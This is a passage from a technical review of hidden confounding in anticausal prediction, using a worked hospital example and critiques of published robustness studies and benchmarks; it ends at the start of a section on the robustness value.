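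The ideal score is also unstable under some shifts. Suppose the trait becomes more common, raising its average by two standard deviations, while its effects stay the same. Patients are one standard deviation sicker on average. The unadjusted model predicts a rise of 0.85, the adjusted model 1.06 and the ideal model only 0.53, because its score excludes the part of breathlessness that comes directly from the trait. The errors become 0.300, 0.330 and 0.684, respectively.

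*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example for a task in which the feature causes the response. When the hidden confounder shifts, predictions from the true direct effect do worse than ordinary least squares, whatever the size of the shift. The ideal feature is therefore the right target if the hidden confounder's association with the response might change, but a poor one if only its prevalence might change.

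### Why held-out data cannot show the problem

Researchers usually test a model on held-out records. If these come from the same hospital as the training data, the trait has the same correlation with severity in both sets, so the test reproduces the first row of the table and ranks the unadjusted model first and the ideal one last. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) makes the same point about non-causal shortcuts, which raise accuracy on a test set from the training distribution but fail on external data that lacks them.

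A larger test set would not help, because a causal model with no trait fits the records exactly as well as the true one. If there were no trait, the adjusted model's error would be 0.326 in any clinic where severity has variance 1. A hospital that trusted its regression would expect that error but could get 0.532 or 0.693.

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study this problem for worst-case error. Several models may fit the training data but imply different worst cases under new shifts. They propose choosing the predictor with the smallest worst-case error across all of those models, and prove that existing robust methods are suboptimal in this situation. Their linear framework allows hidden confounding but assumes that shifts act directly only on the features, not on the response or the hidden confounder,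 so their method would not protect the hospital against the reversed correlations in the table.

Any guarantee about prediction error in a new population needs an assumption about that population. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018) separate the assumption that the relation between some features and the response is the same across the training populations from the assumption that it also holds in the new one. Training data can test only the first assumption.

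Testing at a second hospital is more informative, but the result can be hard to interpret. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) describe a hypothetical sepsis model that passes cross-validation where it was developed but fails elsewhere because the monitoring equipment is different, which reweighting the cases does not fix. They note that a change in the response's distribution given the features could come from a changed mechanism, a shift in a hidden confounder, or selection, and that each needs a different remedy. Passing the second test is not conclusive, since the trait might have the same correlation with severity at both hospitals.

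A hidden confounder can also break the assumptions behind common corrections. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, point out that a change in the distribution of a confounder that influences both feature and response can alter the distributions of the features and the response, and the distribution of each given the other. Corrections for a change in how common the disease is assume that the distribution of breathlessness at a given severity stays the same, which fails if the trait becomes more or less common among equally ill patients.

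### What performance "due to the causal effect" means

Chaibub Neto uses the adjusted features to estimate how much predictive performance is "separately due to" causal effects and to confounding. When a confounder is hidden, both estimates can be far off. In the running example, the adjusted score explains 67% of the variance in severity, while the ideal score explains 53%. The hospital would attribute predictive power that comes from the trait to the disease's effect.

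The error in the confounding figure is larger. The confounding-only score is what remains after subtracting the estimated effect of severity. If the hospital subtracted the true effect, 0.4, the score would contain age, the trait and the error in X, and would explain 42% of the variance. It explains only 14% because the hospital subtracts its estimate, 0.634. A hospital could conclude that confounding contributes little, even though the two confounders alone would predict severity quite well.

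The causal figure can be positive when there is no causal effect. If the disease did not affect breathlessness and the other effects stayed the same, the adjusted score would still explain 7% of the variance. The figure can also be too low. When the trait dulls breathlessness (k = −0.5), the adjusted score explains almost none of the variance, although the ideal score would explain 35%.

The figure therefore measures the accuracy that remains after adjusting for the recorded confounders, in a population like the training one. Interpreting it as the contribution of the causal effect assumes that there are no other confounders.

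### Accuracy against stability

Methods for robust prediction usually give up some accuracy on the training population to perform more stably on others. *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts* (2022) notes that for any predictor one can construct a population where it does poorly, so robustness only makes sense for a specified family of shifts.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues show that the best method depends on the size of the shift. In one example, a feature causes the response with a coefficient of 1, and a hidden confounder raises both. Predicting with the causal coefficient gives an expected squared error of 5.0 however far the feature shifts. Ordinary least squares has an error of 3.7 in training and stays below 5.0 for shifts up to twice the size of those in training. Anchor regression, a compromise between the two, penalises errors that vary with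 a recorded outside variable, such as the experimental batch. With a penalty weight of 5, its error is 4.1 in training and stays below 5.0 for shifts up to about 3.5 times the training size.

The choice also depends on whether the hospital cares about the worst case or the average. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, show that stable models minimise the worst-case error under arbitrarily large shifts, while unstable ones can do better on average. Suppose the hospital's model will serve many clinics whose trait–severity correlations are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The unadjusted model's error would average 0.446, lower than the ideal model's 0.467, but would reach 0.614 in the worst case. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues analyse a case where the effect of the response on a feature varies between populations. Ignoring that feature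 gives a lower average error if the effect varies around zero, or varies enough around another value.

A third option is to use the unstable association but update it for the new population. In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) consider a hidden common cause, such as the hospital's location, that links the disease to a nuisance factor such as demographic group. They train a classifier to predict both the disease and the factor, then use unlabelled cases from the new population to estimate how common each combination is there and reweight the classifier's outputs to match. In their tests, the adapted models beat invariant ones when the disease and the factor were strongly correlated, whether positively or negatively.

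In the running example, the direction of the trait's correlation with severity need not matter. A model given the raw score, age and the trait, and fitted to their current correlations with severity, would have an error of 0.270 whether the trait's correlation was 0.5 or −0.5, and 0.370 if it was zero. The ideal score gives the lowest possible error only when neither age nor the trait is associated with severity. But Sun and colleagues' method needs the nuisance factor to be recorded in the training data, so the hospital could use it for age but not for the trait.

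Reddy and colleagues also favour learning relationships specific to each population, but their argument has a flaw. It relies on mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. They claim that in anticausal tasks, knowing the response does not increase what the features reveal about the population, and knowing the features does not decrease what the response reveals about the population. These two changes are always equal, so both claims can hold only if the changes are zero.

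In the running example, if some property of the clinics has a correlation of 0.5 with the trait, its correlation with severity is 0.25. Among equally breathless patients, its correlation with severity is only 0.07, but not zero. The recommendation may still be sound, but this derivation does not establish it.

In *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026) train a predictor on data from two populations and allow for hidden confounding. A parameter moves the predictor from ordinary least squares on the pooled data towards a solution that depends only on how the populations differ. They prove a sharp bound on the worst-case error over a family of new populations that grows with the parameter.

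That family need not include the shifts the hospital cares about. Suppose the hospital has raw scores from the training population and from the region where the trait–severity correlation reversed. Pooled least squares gives a slope of 0.80, with errors of 0.28 in the training population and 0.61 in the region. As the parameter grows, the slope approaches 1.25 and the errors approach 0.44 and 0.81, so the predictor meant to be robust is worse in both places. At the limiting slope, the gap between the two errors stops changing with the slope, and here that is where the gap is widest. The theorem still holds, but its family excludes the region with the reversed correlation for every value of the parameter.

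### When partial adjustment is still worth making

Adjusting for age gives the hospital partial protection against changes in the age–severity correlation but none against changes in the trait–severity correlation. If only the age–severity correlation changes, through the disease process, adjustment reduces error once that correlation falls from 0.60 to below about 0.47. If the trait–severity correlation has also reversed, the threshold is about 0.40. Across clinics with age–severity correlations spread evenly between −0.6 and 0.6, the average error is 0.429 for the adjusted model, 0.614 for the unadjusted model and 0.467 for the ideal model.

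These thresholds depend on k, which the hospital does not know. Adjustment helps in the running example because it removes most of age's effect on the score, reducing the coefficient from 0.5 to 0.141. If the trait dulled breathlessness (k = −0.5), the adjusted model would predict almost the same severity for everyone. Its error would be stable across clinics, but at close to 1 it would be too high for the model to be useful.

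## What studies on real data have found

The calculations above predict that raw features do best on patients like those in the training data, and that adjusting for age makes predictions more stable when the link between age and disease changes. The one study that tested this on real patients found both. Checking for a hidden confounder is much harder because no dataset records it, and the researchers who blame one rely on indirect evidence.

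### Parkinson's disease and phone sensors

Most tests of the causality-aware method described so far used simulated data or recoloured digits. The exception is an experiment by Neto and colleagues on mPower, a study that collects data on Parkinson's disease through participants' phones. The task is to predict whether someone has Parkinson's from their phone's accelerometer readings. It is anticausal because the disease changes how people move.

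Confounding is common in such studies because participants select themselves, according to *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018). For example, if gender and disease are more strongly associated among the volunteers than in the general population, a classifier can score well by detecting gender from the movement data, then do badly in general use.

Neto and colleagues treated age, divided into three bands, as the confounder. They took their features from a neural network by the team that came second in a public competition on Parkinson's data, and fitted logistic regressions to those features. To get a shifted test set, they drew 900 records in which the association between age and disease was the reverse of that in the full data. They split the rest into 2,933 training records and 901 test records with the same association as in training. They did this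 100 times and compared five approaches:

- causality-aware adjustment of the training and test features
- the same adjustment of the training features only
- matching, applied to the training records only
- reweighting the training records so that age and disease are unrelated
- no adjustment

They scored each approach by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, and published the scores as plots. On the unshifted test set, every adjustment lowered the score. On the shifted test set, the unadjusted classifier's score fell the most, and the fully adjusted classifier's score fell considerably less than any other. The simulations showed the same pattern.

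However, the experiment could not have detected a hidden confounder. The researchers created the shift by choosing records according to age band and disease. Among people of the same age band and disease status, the shifted test set is therefore a random sample of the original data, so any hidden trait is as common there as in the training set. As the hospital example showed, an adjusted model's error stays the same under this kind of selection even when a hidden trait has biased its coefficients. A harder test would use participants recruited in some other way. The researchers also adjusted only for age, so any effect of gender probably remained in the adjusted features.

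Neto and colleagues list eight health studies that balance the confounder in both the training and the test data. Balancing both is a reasonable way to estimate how accurate a stable model could be, but it doesn't produce a stable model, because the confounder will not be balanced among the patients who later use it. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* (2019) also adjusts both the training and the test data, using matching, reweighting or residualisation to see how well each removes the influence of age. It trains random forests on 50 accelerometer features from mPower, over 30 random splits.

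### Hospital signals in medical images

A well-known case of a model relying on an unintended signal involves chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. A network trained on both had an AUROC of 0.93 on new images from those sources, but only 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

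About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. Networks correctly identified an image's source more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking the images by source alone gave an AUROC of 0.86 for pneumonia.

The hospital is a confounder in the sense defined earlier. It is associated with the response because the hospitals see different patients, and it affects the image through the equipment and the way staff use it. Zech and colleagues also varied the strength of the association between hospital and pneumonia by resampling. When both sources had the same pneumonia rate, the network did about equally well on internal and external images. When one had ten times the rate of the other, internal performance rose, but the gain did not carry over to the Indiana images. This is close to a controlled experiment on the coefficient h in the running example, and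 the result agrees with the error formula.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found the same problem in models that detect COVID-19. In many of the public datasets, the positive and negative images came from different places, so anything that revealed an image's origin also predicted its label. The models relied partly on text markers at the edges of the images and on how patients were positioned, and they did much worse on images from other hospitals.

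*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and health-care variables* (Badgeley et al., 2019) measured how much of a model's performance came from such variables. The network detected hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.78. This fell to 0.67 on a test set balanced for patient characteristics, and to 0.52, barely better than chance, on one also balanced for hospital variables such as the scanner used. Researchers who had not recorded these variables could not have balanced the test sets for them, and would have seen only the AUROC of 0.78.

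Recording the hospital would not be enough for the causality-aware method, because the method cannot estimate a coefficient for a hospital that is missing from the training data. An analyst would instead need to record properties that the new hospital shares with the old ones, such as the type of scanner.

Models that use health records also lose accuracy in new populations, though usually by less. In experiments that Reddy and colleagues published in 2025, a tuned neural network predicted diabetes with 87.7% accuracy on people like those in its training data and 83.2% on people from other racial groups. For hospital readmission, the figures were 65.8% and 61.8%. Part of such a drop can come from a difference in how common the condition is. Researchers disagree about how much comes from hidden confounding, a dispute that began with a benchmark that was not about confounding.

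### Causal features on tabular benchmarks

Causal features are supposed to help a model generalise to new populations. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset divides naturally into domains, such as regions or racial groups. Nastl and Hardt trained models on some domains and tested them on new cases from the same domains ("in distribution") and on cases from others ("out of distribution"). They tried boosted decision trees, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for shifting or causal data.

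They sorted the features using published research and medical advice. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affects the response and it is hard to argue that the response affects the feature. A wider "arguably causal" set added features that plausibly affect the response, including some that the response may also affect. For diabetes, the four causal features were education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, since people change their habits after a diagnosis. Six features were effects of diabetes, including high blood pressure, high cholesterol and stroke.

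Models that used all features were the most accurate on every task, both in and out of distribution, up to the margin of error. They also lost no more accuracy in a new domain than models trained only on causal features. Adding effects of the response to the causal features improved accuracy out of distribution. Special-purpose causal learning methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the causal features.

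"Causal" in this study means a cause of Y, which is the first of the two meanings distinguished at the start. The study therefore says little about the causality-aware method, which concerns effects of Y. Only five of the 16 tasks contain any features that the researchers classed as clear effects:

| Task | All features | Clear causes of Y | Clear effects of Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 23 | 4 | 3 |
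| Unemployment | 26 | 11 | 3 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 4 | 6 |
| Hypertension | 18 | 5 | 2 |
| Poverty | 54 | 15 | 6 |

That is 20 of the 146 features in these five tasks, and none in the other eleven. The true number is probably higher, because the arguably causal set includes features such as obesity that both affect the response and are affected by it.

Nastl and Hardt's result can hold even when hidden confounding is serious, as the running example shows. Suppose the hospital compares a model that uses only age, the cause, with one that uses age and the raw breathlessness score. The table gives both models' expected errors in the three populations from the previous section, along with the error for the ideal score.

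| Population | Age only | Age and raw score | Ideal score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as training | 0.640 | 0.276 | 0.467 |
| Trait–severity correlation reversed | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.467 |
| Age–severity correlation reversed | 2.080 | 0.867 | 0.467 |

Using all features beats using only the cause in every population, even where the trait's correlation with severity has reversed. In the two shifted populations, though, a properly adjusted score beats both methods. A benchmark that compares only the first two methods cannot show this. The diabetes and hypertension tasks would suit a fuller comparison because they include effects of the response, likely confounders such as age or sex, and several populations.

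The theory assumes, among other things, that the features contain all the direct causes of Y and that the mechanism producing Y stays the same across domains. Nastl and Hardt conclude that real tabular data rarely meet these assumptions, so they do not think their findings contradict the theory. Their causal sets are also only approximations, because a strict selection rule leaves out some real causes. In their simulations, causal features did best out of distribution only when the shift was strong.

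*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) criticizes the study for not checking whether features were stable before selecting them. It reports that the relation between several of the "causal" features and the response changes between domains, while some non-causal features are stable, so it is unsurprising that models using all features did better. This is a fair point about the interpretation, but practitioners would find it hard to act on, since a feature that is stable across the training domains may not be stable in the next one.

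*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), the source of 14 of the 16 tasks, offers a simpler explanation. It concludes that better accuracy in distribution is likely to bring better accuracy out of distribution. If so, dropping informative features lowers accuracy both in and out of distribution, unless the shift is large enough to make those features harmful.

Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two reasons why models restricted to stable features often perform worse than ordinarily trained models on realistic benchmarks. The available training populations are usually not enough to identify the stable features, and those features may predict only weakly in the population of interest. In their skin cancer example, a model could use only the causes, or also a symptom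 that the shift might not affect. If the symptom is stable, leaving it out discards useful information.

They prove that a few labelled cases from the new population are enough to choose between candidate models if the models' errors there differ by at least roughly the logarithm of the number of candidates, divided by the number of labelled cases. If the difference is smaller, no method can reliably pick the better model. This suggests that causal knowledge is most useful under large shifts, in line with Nastl and Hardt's simulations.

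### The case that hidden confounding is to blame

Reddy and colleagues tried to explain why ordinary training does so well on these benchmarks. They think the populations differ mainly in the distribution of hidden confounders, which disrupts the stable relationships that causal and invariance-based methods look for. They compared five methods on eight of the datasets and averaged each method's results over five random, untuned settings. According to the caption, the averages cover eight datasets, but only the six with more than one training domain are mentioned in the text. The table gives the average out-of-distribution accuracy in percent.

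| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 69.92 | 76.72 | 77.00 |
| Ordinary neural network | 69.70 | 73.84 | 73.29 |
| Group DRO (minimises the worst group's error) | 69.61 | 73.49 | 72.28 |
| IRM (seeks one classifier that is best in every domain) | 61.21 | 62.96 | 64.89 |
| V-REx (penalises unequal errors across domains) | 56.62 | 63.53 | 63.06 |

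In distribution, XGBoost's accuracy averaged 81.24% with the causal features and 85.22% with all features. Between domains, its accuracy fell by 11.3 points with the causal features and by 8.2 points with all features, which agrees with Nastl and Hardt's finding.

The arguably causal features account for 6.80 of XGBoost's 7.08-point gain. For three of the five methods, using all the features does slightly worse than using only the arguably causal ones. These averages support using a broad set of plausible causes, many of which the response may also affect, more strongly than they support including every feature.

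The poor results of the invariance methods partly reflect failures in training. The appendix reports results on five datasets for models tuned over 100 hyperparameter choices per model and dataset. Average out-of-distribution accuracy was 80.89 for the ordinary network, 79.64 for Group DRO and 65.48 for IRM. But IRM's accuracy on the diabetes task was 43.48 with a standard deviation of 31.9 across random seeds, which suggests that some runs had learned nothing useful. On the food-stamp and income tasks its standard deviation was 0.00, so it may have predicted the same class for everyone. Without diabetes, IRM's average rises to 71.0, compared with 80.3 for the ordinary network. IRM still does worse, but where training fails, a hidden confounder isn't needed to explain the poor result.

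### A flaw in the theory

As noted earlier, the two inequalities behind Reddy and colleagues' theory can hold together only as equalities. To see how much this matters, write I(A; B) for the mutual information between A and B, E for the environment, meaning the domain a case comes from, and Ŷ for the model's prediction from the features X. The following relation is exact:

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(X; Y | E) + [I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | X)] − I(X; Y | Ŷ)

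The left side measures how informative the predictions are. The first term on the right is the information the features carry about the response within a domain, and the last term is the part of it that the model fails to extract. Reddy and colleagues argue for learning relationships specific to each domain because, they claim, the bracket vanishes when a hidden confounder affects both X and Y.

For anticausal tasks, their proof needs I(Y; E | X) to be at least as large as I(Y; E). They argue that X is a collider between Y and the hidden confounder, so conditioning on X opens a path between Y and the environment. Conditioning does open that path, but X is also evidence about Y, and I(Y; E | X) cannot exceed the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. If X measures Y accurately, very little uncertainty remains, so the inequality can fail.

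For example, suppose equal numbers of patients come from two clinics, and the hidden trait occurs in 20% of patients at the first and 80% at the second. The disease affects one sixth of people without the trait and five sixths of those with it, so 30% of patients are ill at the first clinic and 70% at the second. A test is positive for 99% of ill people and 1% of healthy people, and the trait raises both rates by 0.1 percentage points. The trait is therefore a weak hidden confounder.

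In this example, I(Y; E) is 0.119 bits and I(Y; E | X) is 0.0045 bits, so the inequality fails by a wide margin. If the model reports the test result, its predictions carry 0.921 bits of information about the disease, but the formula without the bracket gives 0.807. The bracket is only 12% of the total here, so the formula may still be a useful approximation in some datasets, but it does not hold in general. The proof for tasks where the features cause the response has the same problem.

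The later version does not correct this. The slides for its presentation at the ICLR conference in 2026, *When Shifts Happen* by Abbavaram, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, repeat the inequalities, the theorem and the accuracies in the table above. In that version's abstract, Reddy and colleagues still describe the need for domain-specific relationships as proved. (Abbavaram and Reddy are the same person, with the names in a different order.)

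### Impossible measurements

Reddy and colleagues also measured the shifts in the eight datasets. They call I(Y; E | X) "concept shift", meaning a change in how the response depends on the features. The labels are binary, such as whether someone has diabetes, so this quantity cannot exceed one bit. The researchers mention this limit in their appendix, but they report a concept shift between 1.88 and 2.13 in seven of the eight datasets.

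The other three measurements in the same table allow a rough check, because

I(Y; E | X) = I(Y; E) + I(X; E | Y) − I(X; E)

| Dataset | Concept shift as reported | Concept shift implied by the other three measurements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital readmission | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Food stamps | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Public health coverage | 1.945 | 0.421 |
| Unemployment | 2.010 | 0.022 |
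| Diabetes | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Hypertension | 1.883 | 0.236 |
| ASSISTments (an online tutoring system) | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The implied values come from the same estimator, so they are not reliable either, but they are at least possible. In seven of the eight datasets, they are larger than the label shift, I(Y; E). The paper derives the opposite relation for tasks where the features cause the response, and it classifies most of the benchmark as tasks of this kind.

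The estimator is the most likely cause. The published code of Reddy and colleagues uses a library called npeet, whose standard methods estimate information from distances between neighbouring data points. These methods suit continuous variables but can be badly wrong for labels and domains, which take only a few values. The small reported standard deviations, 0.004 or less for concept shift, don't rule this out, because they measure variation between random subsets of the same data and would be just as small for an estimator that is consistently wrong.

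### Why observed shift is weak evidence

Even with perfect measurements, the inference from shift to hidden confounding would be weak. Reddy and colleagues find that the distributions of X, of Y, and of each given the other all change between domains, and they take this to indicate hidden confounding shifts. But two unrelated changes can produce the same pattern without hidden confounding. Suppose the disease is more common at a second hospital, and that hospital words its breathlessness questionnaire differently. The higher prevalence changes the distributions of severity, of breathlessness, and of severity given breathlessness. The different wording changes the distribution of breathlessness given severity. All four distributions shift, even though no variable influences both severity and breathlessness.

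A domain can also affect the response directly. American states set their own rules for food stamps, as Reddy and colleagues note, so identical households in different states may differ in whether they qualify. The different rules change the mechanism that produces Y, and no adjustment of the features would remove that change.

As a qualitative check, the researchers asked GPT-4o, a language model, to list possible hidden confounders for each dataset. Its suggestions are sensible, such as local economic conditions and cultural attitudes to welfare for food stamps, and socioeconomic status for hypertension. But because the researchers told it to provide hidden confounders, it would have produced a list whether or not any mattered. They also asked for variables outside the dataset, yet GPT-4o listed "health and disability status" for the unemployment data, which already record disability.

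The paper's other evidence is that accuracy correlates positively with the quantity to be maximised under its theory, the first term of the formula minus the last. By the exact relation, this quantity differs from the information in the model's predictions only by the bracket, which is near zero for the trained models, according to the appendix. The correlation therefore mainly shows that models with more informative predictions are more accurate, which would be true with or without a confounder.

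A second measure, sign consistency, is meant to show which terms improve when accuracy does. However, its formula in the appendix counts how often a term moves in the helpful direction as features are added, without including accuracy. Adding features cannot reduce the information they carry about the response within a domain, apart from losses in the model's representation and errors in estimation. XGBoost's score of 0.89 on that term is therefore close to what the mathematics guarantees.

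The simulations are more convincing because the researchers know that a hidden confounder exists. In the simplest one, a confounder U has an effect of 0.3 on a feature and −2 on the response, and the feature has an effect of 1 on the response. The average of U differs between domains. Within each domain the response rises with the feature, but a model trained on the pooled data learns that it falls. Adding up to 20 proxies, which are other variables that U influences, steadily reduces the error on new domains. The features cause the response in these simulations, so the results do not show how much proxies would help when the features are effects of the response.

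Other factors could also explain XGBoost's lead on the real data. In their follow-up, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency*, Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have attributed the success of boosting partly to its lower variance, its handling of missing variables and its selection of features. Each of these would help on messy tabular data even without hidden confounders.

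## How hidden confounding can be detected and its size bounded

An analyst who has adjusted the features for age can test whether the predictions still depend on it. *Causality-based tests to detect the influence of confounders* derives such a test from the causal diagram. If the adjustment has removed the direct effect of age on breathlessness, age can affect the prediction only through severity, so the prediction should be independent of age among equally sick patients. Fairness researchers call this condition separation, usually with a protected attribute such as sex in place of age.

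The test can detect failures that don't show up in accuracy. On the Parkinson's data from mPower, random forests trained on residualised features had a higher AUROC than forests trained on raw ones, but their predictions failed the test. The four features that were least important before residualisation became the most important after it. At least one of them was binary, and subtracting a linear function of age from a binary feature leaves a value from which the patient's age can be recovered.

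### Why least squares always passes

The causality-aware score passes this test on patients like those in the training data, whatever the hidden trait does. In the running example, the score is the fitted severity term plus the regression's residual:

X* = 0.634Y + residual

Least squares always produces a residual that is uncorrelated with both Y and C. Among equally sick patients, X* varies only through this residual, so its partial correlation with age, given severity, is exactly zero. Changing h or k changes the coefficients, but the partial correlation stays zero. It is also zero in held-out patients from the same hospital, apart from sampling error.

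The test can detect a badly shaped model, as it did in Chaibub Neto's simulations with squared effects, but not a missing confounder.

The test can even reject a better adjustment. If the hospital knew the true effect of age, 0.5, and subtracted that instead of the least-squares estimate, 0.359, the score would contain no direct effect of age. Its partial correlation with age would still be −0.25, because the score still contains the trait, and among equally sick patients the older ones carry the trait less often. The least-squares score passes because the age effect left in it exactly cancels this negative correlation.

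### Repeating the test on other patients

The two may no longer balance in a new population. The table gives results for the earlier populations, assuming the hospital has severity scores for the new patients. The two coefficients come from a new regression of raw breathlessness on severity and age in each population.

| Population | Coefficient of severity | Coefficient of age | Partial correlation of X* with age, given severity | Error of the adjusted model |
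| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 0.634 | 0.359 | 0 | 0.326 |
| Clinic selects on age and severity, reversing their correlation | 0.634 | 0.359 | 0 | 0.326 |
| Vaccination reverses the age–severity correlation | 0.634 | 0.641 | 0.45 | 0.532 |
| Screening reverses the trait–severity correlation | 0.166 | 0.641 | 0.45 | 0.693 |
| Both vaccination and screening | 0.166 | 0.359 | 0 | 0.899 |

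About 40 labelled patients would usually be enough to detect a partial correlation of 0.45. But the test passes in the last row, where the adjusted model does worst, because the two reversals cancel in the link between age and the trait. It also passes when a clinic selects patients by age and severity, as Neto and colleagues did to create their shifted mPower test set.

Comparing both regression coefficients is a better test. If age were the only confounder, the coefficients would be 0.4 and 0.5 in every row, but the severity coefficient in the last row falls from 0.634 to 0.166.

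The comparison assumes that severity, age and the trait produce breathlessness in the same way everywhere. A questionnaire that led older people to report more breathlessness would also raise the age coefficient, even if the trait were not involved. Stable coefficients are no more conclusive than stable accuracy at a second hospital.

### A feature the disease cannot affect

The hospital can also look for an association that the disease could not have caused. Suppose it has each patient's lung function from a school medical examination, decades before the disease began. Suppose the trait affects this measurement with a coefficient of 0.3 and age has no effect on it. Regressing the measurement on severity and age gives severity a coefficient of 0.234, although severity's true effect is zero.

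The standard error is about 0.12 with 100 patients, which leaves the result borderline, and about 0.04 with 1,000, which makes the result clear.

This test assumes that the early measurement did not influence the disease. If weak lungs in childhood make people more vulnerable to the disease, the association is causal but runs from lungs to disease. A positive result also reveals little about the bias in the breathlessness score, since the trait may affect the two measurements by different amounts, and correcting the bias takes further assumptions. A null result might only mean that the trait does not affect the early measurement. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) call null findings on such placebo tests "certainly not dispositive" in *Making sense of sensitivity*.

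### Traces in the shape of the data

Some methods look for hidden confounding in a single dataset, without a second population or a special feature. *Causal Regularization* (Janzing, 2019) uses one that Janzing and Schölkopf proposed in 2018 for settings where many features jointly cause one response. A hidden common cause distorts the regression coefficients most along combinations of features that vary little. For example, the typical distortion is four times as large along a combination with variance 0.25 as along one with variance 4. Coefficients that concentrate in the low-variance directions therefore suggest confounding, and the degree of concentration gives an estimate of its strength.

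The estimate assumes that the true effects and the confounder's effects both point in random directions, and it relies on approximations that need many features. It also depends on the features' units. If the features are uncorrelated, rescaling each to variance 1 gives every direction the same variance and erases the signal. Janzing asks readers not to quote the paper's main claim, that standard regularisation can reduce confounding, without also stating its strong assumptions. The hospital example has a more basic problem, because severity is a single cause with many effects, so there are no low-variance directions among the causes to examine.

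Hidden confounding may also be detectable when the variables are not normally distributed. If there is no hidden confounder and the effects are linear, the residual from regressing breathlessness on severity and age is the error in X, which is independent of both. With a hidden trait, the residual is still uncorrelated with severity and age but may depend on them. If the variables are jointly normal, uncorrelated also means independent, so this check cannot detect the trait.

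Suppose instead that half of people have the trait, the rest lack it, and everything else is normally distributed. The regression implicitly predicts the trait with a straight line, which overshoots for patients much sicker than their age would suggest, because the probability of having the trait cannot exceed 1. The average residual is +0.044 for patients one standard deviation sicker than expected and −0.085 for patients two standard deviations sicker. The residuals have a standard deviation of 0.44, so this curve accounts for only about 1% of their variance. Even an analyst who knew what shape to look for would need several hundred records to find it, and a slight curve in the disease's own effect could look much the same.

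### Learned detectors

Several recent systems learn to detect traces of hidden confounding from simulated data instead of testing for one trace at a time. *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) trains a neural network of about 139 million parameters on simulated datasets whose causal diagrams are known. Given a new table of data, the network estimates the probability of each causal arrow and, separately, the probability that each pair of variables shares a hidden common cause.

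The researchers tested the second output by hiding variables from datasets with known diagrams. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged pairs that are confounded with the share of confounded pairs that the method flags, where 1 is perfect. They compared it with FCI, a classical method based on independence tests, and CDFM, another pretrained network.

| Test data | FoundCause | FCI | CDFM |
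| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulations like the training data | 0.299 | 0.197 | 0.111 |
| Five benchmark networks with influential variables hidden | 0.152 | 0.202 | 0.126 |
| Fourteen benchmark datasets with random variables hidden | 0.087 | 0.064 | 0.052 |

These scores are too low for the hospital to rely on a verdict either way. The hospital's case may also be harder than average, because severity and breathlessness share a hidden cause and one also causes the other. When the researchers left out pairs in which one variable causes the other, directly or indirectly, FoundCause's score on the fourteen datasets rose from 0.087 to 0.158. Even when FCI works perfectly, it cannot flag a pair like the hospital's, because its output shows only the causal arrow.

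Better training would not remove the main limit on learned methods. Blöbaum and colleagues note that these methods face the same identification problem as classical ones, with the training data acting as a prior. When the variables are normal and the effects linear, the records contain no information about the trait, so a network's answer would reflect how often its simulations contained hidden confounders.

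### How strong the confounder would have to be

If the hospital cannot tell whether a trait exists, it can still ask how strong one would have to be to change its conclusions. Cinelli and Hazlett express the bias of a regression coefficient in terms of two unknowns, both shares of variance. In the hospital's case they are:

- R²_Y, the share of the variance in severity left over after accounting for age that the hidden confounder explains
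- R²_X, the share of the variance in breathlessness left over after accounting for severity and age that it explains

The size of the bias is then

√[R²_X × R²_Y / (1 − R²_Y)] × sd(X given Y and C) / sd(Y given C)

The hospital can compute the two standard deviations from its own records, and in the running example they are 0.44 and 0.80. R²_Y, the share of severity's remaining variance that the trait explains, is 0.39, as found earlier. Severity and age leave 0.195 of breathlessness's variance unexplained, and the trait accounts for 0.055 of that, so R²_X is 0.28. The formula then gives a bias of 0.234, the same value derived earlier from the path coefficients.

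The bias grows without limit as R²_Y approaches 1, but R²_X has a limited effect because it cannot exceed 1. An analyst who can argue that hidden variables explain little of the variation in severity therefore has strong grounds for believing the bias is small, even without knowing what else affects breathlessness.

A limit on the bias also limits how much of age remains in the adjusted score, because the amount that remains is the bias multiplied by a (0.234 × 0.6 = 0.141). If a hospital has many features, R²_Y is the same for all of them and only R²_X varies, so one judgement about severity applies to the whole dataset. With several hidden confounders, or ones with nonlinear effects, the formula gives an upper bound on the bias.

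### The robustness value

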